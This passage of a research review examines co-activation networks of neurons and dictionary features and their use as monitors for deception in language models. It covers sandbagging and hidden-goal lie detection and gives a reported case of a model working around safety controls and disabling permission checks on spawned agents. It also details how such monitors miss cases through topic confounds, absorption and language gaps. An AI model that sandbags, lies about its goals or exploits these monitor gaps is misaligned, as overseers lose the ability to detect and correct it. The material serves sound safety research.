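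To see how the six work together, the researchers kept or removed each one in all 64 combinations, using 100 prompts. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except for the always-on ones.

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
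| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. This redundancy is a practical reason to look for groups before running ablations, since testing every possible set of six among hundreds of thousands of neurons would be impossible.

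Not all communities are redundant. In a seven-neuron community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Some communities may consist of neurons that can substitute for one another, and others may be chains in which each step is essential, but knowing which neurons belong to a community doesn't show which kind it is.

### No single resolution is enough

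Shilov and colleagues chose their six resolutions by trying 14, from 0.25 to 2,048, and evaluating every possible subset. The table gives the best subset of each size.

| Resolutions pooled | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128 and 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 10.28% |
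| All 14 | 10.37% |

The best single resolution misses about 45% of the prompts that the full sweep explains. Part of the gain from pooling may be due to chance, because each added resolution gives a prompt more groups to match. The choice of six was stable, though, since selecting with only the prompts used to build the communities gave the same set.

Pooling allows only limited overlap between communities. The results were also sensitive to the text used to build the network. Failing to find a community for some behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

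### Activation against attribution

Shilov and colleagues used attribution to build their network, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how well co-activation works. But in a smaller experiment with one million prompts, they repeated the search with eight ways of scoring neurons. Three used activation alone, so they produced a form of co-activation network. The later steps and the three causal tests stayed the same. The table shows how many of 852,263 prompts the first 10,000 communities explained when each community added was the one that explained the most new prompts.

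| How they scored neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled communities* | *2.91%* |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
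| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether co-activation finds functional units in a language model, and it is discouraging. Activation was a poor guide by itself, and combining it with the gradient made the communities explain 3.7 times as many prompts. Standardising each neuron's activation did not help, so the problem was not simply that some neurons always have large activations. Activation does contain useful information, since the combination also worked much better than the gradient alone.

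This comparison does not show that co-activation is no better than chance. The researchers made the shuffled communities by taking attribution-based communities that had each explained at least one prompt and exchanging their neurons within each layer. Every neuron in a shuffled community had therefore been selected by attribution and came from a successful community. This is a good control for the attribution method because it tests whether the grouping matters when the neurons are fixed. It is too strict a baseline for activation-based groups, whose neurons were not selected this way. A fair baseline for those groups would shuffle their own neurons.

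The experiment also changed both the selection and the grouping of neurons, because the score determines which five neurons per layer enter the network for each prompt, and therefore which pairs appear together. Activation might do badly because it selects the wrong neurons, groups the right ones wrongly, or both. If selection is the main problem, co-activation could still be a good way to group components that an analyst has already found influential.

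The tests favour attribution because they measure how much the next-token prediction changes when neurons at the last token are turned off, and attribution estimates almost the same thing. A group of neurons that gathers information for use many tokens later could have an important function and still fail the tests. Looking only at the last token also excludes units that span several positions, such as one that reads the numbers in "2+5=" and another that adds them. Keeping only five of the 14,336 neurons in each layer discards most of the activity that a co-activation analysis would normally use.

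### From neurons to dictionary features

All of this evidence concerns neurons, and activation may mean something different for SAE features. A neuron is rarely at exactly zero, so ranking among the five most active in its layer is a crude sign that it has detected something. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so any activation is informative. Co-activation therefore has a better chance of finding functional units among features than among neurons.

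But some dictionary features are almost the same as neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the encoder and decoder vectors of each feature in 13 public transcoders with the input and output directions of individual MLP neurons. It called a feature a neuron feature if both vectors closely matched the same neuron. The table uses a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cut-off and averages over the layers in each half of the model.

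| Transcoder | Share of dictionary, first half | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 features per layer | 26% | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 features per layer | 24% | 22% | 43% | 35% |

The shares depend on the layer and the cut-off. Two-thirds of the way through Llama, with a cut-off of 0.6, neuron features account for 65% of the active features in this transcoder. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, a neuron's activation usually predicted very well whether its matching feature was active. However, in the one layer where the researchers compared rates, the features were active only about a third as often as their neurons.

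The results from Llama neurons probably carry over fairly well to dictionary features that copy a neuron's output direction. Such a feature affects later layers in much the same way as the neuron, so knowing when it is active leaves us just as uncertain about what it does. The feature responds more selectively than the neuron, though, which should make co-activation somewhat less noisy.

An addition experiment shows that the same mechanism can appear both as neurons and as transcoder features. In layer 18 of Llama, zeroing the 28 addition neurons reduced accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 features from a wide transcoder because they wrote to the same small part of the residual stream, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Of these features, 63 closely matched an addition neuron's output direction, and removing them alone reduced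 accuracy only to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy far more than removing the 63, which is hard to explain if the 24 do nothing. As with the "an" neurons, testing parts of a group separately can miss what they do together.

Features that aren't copies of neurons are harder to judge. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they vary more between training runs and contribute little to matching the MLP's response to small changes. But some of them detect things that no single neuron does. Transcoder features for Gemma 3 4B cleanly picked out 76% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while neurons picked out almost none. We could learn about the text from the co-activation of such features, even if we learn little from them about the MLP's computation.

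The comparison is also less relevant to the main experiments by Deng and colleagues, which used SAEs trained on the residual stream instead of a single MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study those SAEs. In SAEs trained on one MLP layer's output, only about 4% of features matched a neuron, even with a looser cut-off of 0.5.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether the SAE features whose activity best predicts a model's output are also the ones that change it. They used eleven tasks and four pairs of models and SAEs, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In cases where ablating a feature had an effect, attribution correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time. A linear prediction from the feature's activity was right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably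 in part because it used only the last token and so implied no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

Sets of features selected by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on an activity-based measure barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the first ablation altered the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch is.

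They also prove that activity data can leave the effect of an intervention completely undetermined. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activations $x$, and let $x_1$ be one of the observed activation vectors. Choose a direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed vector, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ fit the data equally well. But if an intervention changes the activations by $u$, their predictions differ by $\zeta \cdot u$, which can be any number unless $u$ is perpendicular to $\zeta$. With eleven prompts, the observed differences span at most ten dimensions, and almost every intervention has a $u$ outside that span.

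This applies especially to networks built from a single short prompt. It matters less for networks built from millions of tokens of mixed text, where activations probably vary in every direction. The experimental results are the stronger argument in that case. They also concern methods that at least compare features with the model's output, whereas a co-activation network only compares features with one another.

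### Why the two studies differ

The contrast between the two studies is smaller than it first appears, because they asked different things of co-activation.

| | Deng and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues, groups from activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Components | SAE features of the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Text | One short prompt per question | A million varied prompts |
| Choice of groups | By hand, guided by ablation | Automatic |
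| Test | Produce a specified different answer | Be necessary and sufficient in some layers |

Narrow prompts remove much of what makes co-activation misleading. In varied text, components can be active together because of the subject, the format or the position in a sentence, and only some of these matter to the next token. The prompt about China's capital doesn't mix code and prose, and it differs from the prompt about Nigeria's capital almost only in the country's name, so features active on the word "China" are very likely related to China.

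Ablation also picked out the few influential components for Deng and colleagues, which was part of what the gradient did for Shilov and colleagues. But this can't fully explain the difference in their results, because Shilov and colleagues also counted only the groups that passed causal tests, and their groups built from activation still explained few prompts. Deng and colleagues also had the advantages of knowing which behaviour they wanted, merging components to get it, and adjusting the strength of the intervention. They did not require a group to be sufficient when the rest of a layer was off.

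The results are therefore compatible. Co-activation can yield useful candidate groups when an analyst has a specific behaviour in mind and checks each group by intervention. It has so far produced few groups that pass strict tests, at least for neurons, when run on broad text without information about effects.

Nobody has yet separated the choice of components from the way of linking them. A researcher could do so with one dictionary and one body of text, by building four networks:

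| | Link features that are active together | Link features that are influential together |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the most active features | Standard co-activation | Tests the linking step |
| Start with the most influential features | Tests the selection step | Closest to Shilov and colleagues |

Each network would need a shuffled baseline made from its own features, and the same tests on new prompts. If the bottom-left network did nearly as well as the bottom-right one, co-activation would be a sound way to group features once attribution had chosen them. This would add little compute, since attribution needs only one backward pass per prompt.

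## What this means for safety monitoring

A module can be useful for monitoring without being a functional unit. It only has to score high when a model is doing something dangerous and low when it isn't. But a monitor runs on millions of responses, nearly all of them harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can make it useless.

### How a module monitor would work

An analyst would begin with responses labelled honest or deceptive and look for a module whose eigenfeature is higher on the deceptive ones. This is WGCNA's trait step, with deception as the trait. The same approach could find modules for hazardous knowledge or refusal. The monitor would then score each new response by the eigenfeature's highest value at any token:

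$$s = \max_t \sum_{i \in M} w_i\, z_{it}, \qquad \text{alarm if } s > \tau$$

$M$ is the module, $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the eigenfeature, and $z_{it}$ is the feature's standardised strength at token $t$. The analyst chooses the cut-off $\tau$ to keep false alarms on harmless text at an acceptable level.

The established alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but its weights are trained to best separate the labelled examples. An eigenfeature's weights capture as much of the module's variation as possible, so the labels affect only the choice of module and cut-off. This leaves less room for overfitting, but a module may vary most in a way unrelated to deception.

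*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. They trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They also restricted the probes to a few principal components of the training activations. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

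| What the probe could use | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 components chosen with labels from the test set | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing the components that explained the most variance did far worse than choosing them with test labels. An eigenfeature is also chosen for its variance, although it comes from one module rather than the whole activation vector. The experiment used only one model and one training set. The bottom row is an upper limit, because a real monitor wouldn't have labels for unfamiliar kinds of deception. Still, restricting a probe to the right small set of directions clearly helped it generalise, so a module might be more useful as a list of features for training a probe than as a score itself.

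### What a group could add

A single feature tends to cover a narrow part of a dangerous subject. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, catalogued 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They paired queries about a sensitive concept with rewrites that left the concept out. A feature qualified if more than three-quarters of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it was active on more than a fifth of the queries containing the concept. They set the second threshold low because a feature usually represents only part of a concept. A monitor that relied on one such feature could miss almost four-fifths of the queries it was supposed to detect.

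Even several features together can miss the same case. When Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, three features closely tracked whether it classed them as pornographic. One responded to what the site contained and the other two to patterns in its address. All three barely responded to onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classed it as an adult site. A larger group might have included whatever the model used to classify that site. But a group can also add false alarms. The two address features responded much more than the content feature to invented addresses that only looked pornographic.

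A group of features catches more dangerous responses than a single feature only if its members miss different ones. Suppose ten features each miss half of all dangerous responses. If their misses were independent, all ten would miss only about one response in 1,000. If they always fired together, the group would miss half, the same as one feature alone. Co-activation groups features that fire together, so the features in a module tend to miss the same responses. For better coverage, an analyst would want features that respond to different examples of the same danger, but co-activation may put those in separate modules.

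The better argument for modules is that finding them doesn't require labels. A probe's training data has to contain something like the behaviour it should detect, whereas an analyst can browse modules for behaviours that nobody thought to label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of methods that Anthropic applied to its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". If features like these began to form a module during routine coding tasks, an analyst would have good reason to read the transcripts. An automatic alarm would be premature, because without labelled examples nobody can measure how often it would be wrong.

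### How errors in the network become errors in the monitor

A module that reflects a topic would flag discussions of deception instead of deception itself. It might flag a detective novel and miss a model's lie about whether it ran a test. In an experiment from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), two models denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them had it and was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, and the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so a module that tracked only the subject of the conversation would score both denials alike. The researchers' strongest probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

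The summary score is unreliable when a module's features have very different densities. If the analyst computes the eigenfeature from raw strengths, a hub can dominate it. For on/off features, a density of 0.5 gives about 250 times the variance of a density of 0.001. Standardising the features fixes this but can give rare features too much weight. When a feature of density $p$ fires, its standardised value is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at a density of 0.5, about 10 at 0.01 and about 100 at 0.0001. One stray activation of the rarest feature could then trigger the alarm. Capping each feature's contribution would limit this effect.

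A setting that merges modules can hide a small dangerous module inside a larger harmless one. Suppose ten features for concealing evidence end up in a module with 990 features for ordinary computer security, all with equal weights and strengths. A response that activated all ten dangerous features and nothing else would score lower than a response that activated eleven harmless features.

Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to notice. A general feature for deception might be inactive on falsified invoices because a narrower feature activates instead. If the narrower feature is outside the module, the monitor will give that kind of deception a low score, even if it performs well on other kinds.

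A module is also a list of entries in one particular dictionary. When a developer updates the model and trains a new dictionary, the analyst has to find the module again and recalibrate the cut-off, and the new dictionary may contain few safety features. At one layer of Qwen, the number of safety features that Weng and colleagues could identify depended heavily on how many features the SAE kept active at each token. They identified 366 with 20 active features, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000 and none with 2,000. Better training may reduce the instability between seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on the size of an SAE's weights increased the share of features that three seeds had in common, although only in a model with 70 million parameters.

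A monitor that reads a model's activations can fail on the same inputs as the model's own safeguards. In a case study by Weng and colleagues, a harmful request in English activated features for the relevant kinds of abuse, and the model refused it. A similar request in Hindi activated those features weakly or not at all, and the model didn't respond safely. The researchers concluded that the model didn't understand the concepts in Hindi. A module made of the same features would have been inactive on the Hindi request, where a monitor was most needed because the model's safeguards had failed.

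### Rare features and rare behaviour

The features that matter most for safety may be too rare to place in a network. A feature that fires once per million tokens will appear about once in a million-token sample, the size Deng and Jin used for Gemma 3, and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If two such features each appear once, their phi is 1 if they fire on the same token and practically 0 otherwise. An analyst would need roughly 100 appearances, or 100 million tokens, to estimate how often one accompanies the other to within about ten percentage points.

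Adding more dangerous text to the sample takes fewer resources, but it brings back the problem of mixed corpora. Weng and colleagues described their features using 200,000 queries, a quarter of which contained risky content. In a network built from those queries, many links between safety features could reflect only the mix of risky and other queries.

Rare behaviour causes a separate problem even for a monitor that works well. Let $b$ be the fraction of responses that are dangerous, $d$ the fraction of those that the monitor detects, and $f$ its false alarm rate on the rest. The share of alarms that are right is

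$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and the monitor detects 90% of these cases with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million responses, it will catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9% of its alarms will be right. At five minutes per alarm, people would spend about 840 hours to find those 90 cases. The false alarm rate has to be far lower before most alarms are worth reading:

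| False alarm rate | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The assumed rate of deception isn't unrealistically low. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

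High test scores can hide this problem. The probe that caught 94% of hidden-goal lies had an AUROC of 0.995, but with its 3% false alarm rate and the same rarity, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be right. A stricter cut-off would raise that share but miss more lies. The three-quarters requirement in *Safe-SAIL* applies to a test set in which half the queries contained the concept, so it gives little idea of how many alarms would be right in ordinary use.

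A second, more expensive monitor can review the first one's alarms. If it also had 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 45% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used a probe to look for requests for help with cyberattacks and passed only the uncertain cases to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A module score could serve as the cheap first stage, but a second monitor that also reacted to the topic would repeat many of its false alarms.

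### Steering and sandbagging experiments

No published study appears to have tested a co-activation module as an alarm. The closest experiments use co-activation to change a model's behaviour or to compare its behaviour under two conditions.

*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents an SAE trained with a network that links neurons that often activate together. The training encourages each decoder direction to give similar values to linked neurons, which ordinary SAE training does not do. The method then uses these directions to steer the model towards refusing harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, adding the network to an otherwise identical system improved a measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on one benchmark of harmful requests and 16.8 on another, while refusals of harmless requests stayed low.

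This is good evidence that co-activation can carry information useful for safety, since the methods compared differed only in whether they used the co-activation network. But the evidence is about links between neurons rather than modules of features, and about steering rather than detection. Training a version with the network's links shuffled would show whether the particular links matter or whether any smoothing would help.

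*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes an SAE-based defence that keeps the topic fixed by comparing the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. The defence selects the features that differ. Across four models and thirteen kinds of attack, it did as well as or better than defences that used the activations directly. It doesn't use a co-activation network, but an analyst could use similar pairs to choose modules for a monitor.

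*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct network study of a deceptive behaviour. The researchers linked attention heads whose activity varied together over 400 questions, once while a model answered honestly and once while a prompt encouraged it to sandbag by answering wrongly. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities, heads had fewer links within their own community during sandbagging. The drops were small, at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

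Niyigaba and colleagues then ablated the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than ablating random heads did on average, even when the random heads matched the selected ones by layer or by number of links. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Much of the work on feature modules lacks controls like these.

The results have several possible explanations. The sandbagging prompt changed the model's instruction as well as the wording, so an unusual but honest instruction would have been a closer control. The ablation might also have worked by preventing the model from following the instruction to underperform. In models that researchers had trained rather than prompted to hide an ability, adding the ablation to simple prompting methods raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The researchers say they haven't established a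 causal relationship between the networks and sandbagging. The method also needs hundreds of answers under two known conditions, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a single response is sandbagging.

### Dictionary features compared with probes

SAE features would be a good basis for monitors if they separated deception from honesty more cleanly than raw activations do. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 27B, training the same types of probe on one layer's activations and on its 131,072 SAE features. The training examples covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the probes were tested on other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROCs for the paper's standard linear probe, and for probes trained on half of each test set using the model's activations after a follow-up question.

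| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features | Activations, trained on the same kind of lie | SAE features, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions with a harmful purpose | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

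SAE features did no better than activations, and did slightly worse on two kinds of lie. Neither type of probe transferred well, which is the larger problem. When the model denied having hazardous knowledge, both tended to give honest answers higher scores than lies. The right-hand columns show that the activations and the features contained relevant information, but the probes didn't learn to use it from the training examples. Moustafa and colleagues tested only one layer with the SAE and trained on 1,000 examples, so other settings might favour one type of probe.

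More varied training data seem to help a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood and trained probes that read several layers and many tokens. Performance improved as they added training data. On tests in which an agent secretly pursues a second task, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also asked the model a follow-up question about its conduct and compared the activations for "yes" and "no" answers. Their models and tests differed from those of Moustafa and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

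Deception may also be too varied for one detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing a different probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. A module monitor would therefore probably need several modules, each with its own cut-off. Each additional module would add false alarms, which matter a great deal when deception is rare.

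None of these studies tested groups of features found by co-activation. A probe trained on all the SAE features could learn a module's weights if they were the best ones for its training examples, so a module is unlikely to outperform that probe on familiar kinds of deception. It is more likely to do so on unfamiliar kinds, where using fewer directions helped the probes of Yoo and Skapars.

### What laboratories use

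The monitors that AI companies described in 2026 rely on simpler signals. Google uses probes of the kind Kramár and colleagues developed to detect when Gemini users ask for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language model asked to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When setting cut-offs, the researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on harmless requests. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and that their improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

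OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists several layers of protection, including safety training, behavioural tests, code review by agents and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The system card for OpenAI's Astra model, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's alignment as the main way to prevent harm in large-scale use. According to the card, monitoring is mainly useful for making misbehaviour more visible.

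Anthropic uses classifiers and dictionary features for different purposes. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the model's safety classifiers cautiously and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes greater use of the model's internal activity, in a search for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't mention it. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered. This fits the evidence from Llama neurons, where attribution produced far better groups than activation did. It also suggests that modules could realistically help organise features during an investigation in which people can check each lead.

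### Checks before an alarm relies on a module

A module should pass five checks before anyone relies on its alarms.

| Check | What a useful module should do |
|---|---|
| Held-out text | Keep its structure in new corpora, and stay quiet on harmless text about the same subject |
| Null models | Outperform modules found in shuffled data and random groups of similar size and density |
| Retrained dictionaries | Have a counterpart in a dictionary from another seed that raises alarms on the same responses |
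| Intervention | Reduce the behaviour when ablated, by more than matched random groups do |
| Simple probe | Detect more than a linear probe with the same labels and false alarm rate |

To be 95% confident that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.01%, an analyst would need to test it on about 30,000 held-out harmless responses with no false alarms. These should include text that resembles what the monitor is meant to catch, such as security research and fiction about liars, because random web text would make the monitor look better than it is.

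The null models have to repeat the search for the best module. If an analyst compares 500 unrelated modules with 200 labelled responses, the largest correlation will typically be about 0.23 by chance. The analyst should therefore compare the chosen module with the best of 500 random groups, not the average one.

A module can serve as an alarm without intervention experiments if its activity reliably accompanies the behaviour being monitored. But after fine-tuning, the module may stop activating while the behaviour continues. If the behaviour depends on the module, it is harder for the model to produce one without activating the other. An ablation on the current model still can't rule this failure out, because further training may create another way to produce the behaviour.

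A useful last check would compare two probes trained on the same labels, one on all the activations and one on only the module's features. If the restricted probe did best on unfamiliar kinds of deception, the module would be a useful selection of features, even if its eigenfeature summarized them poorly. If the ordinary probe did best everywhere, using the module would mean maintaining a dictionary without improving detection.
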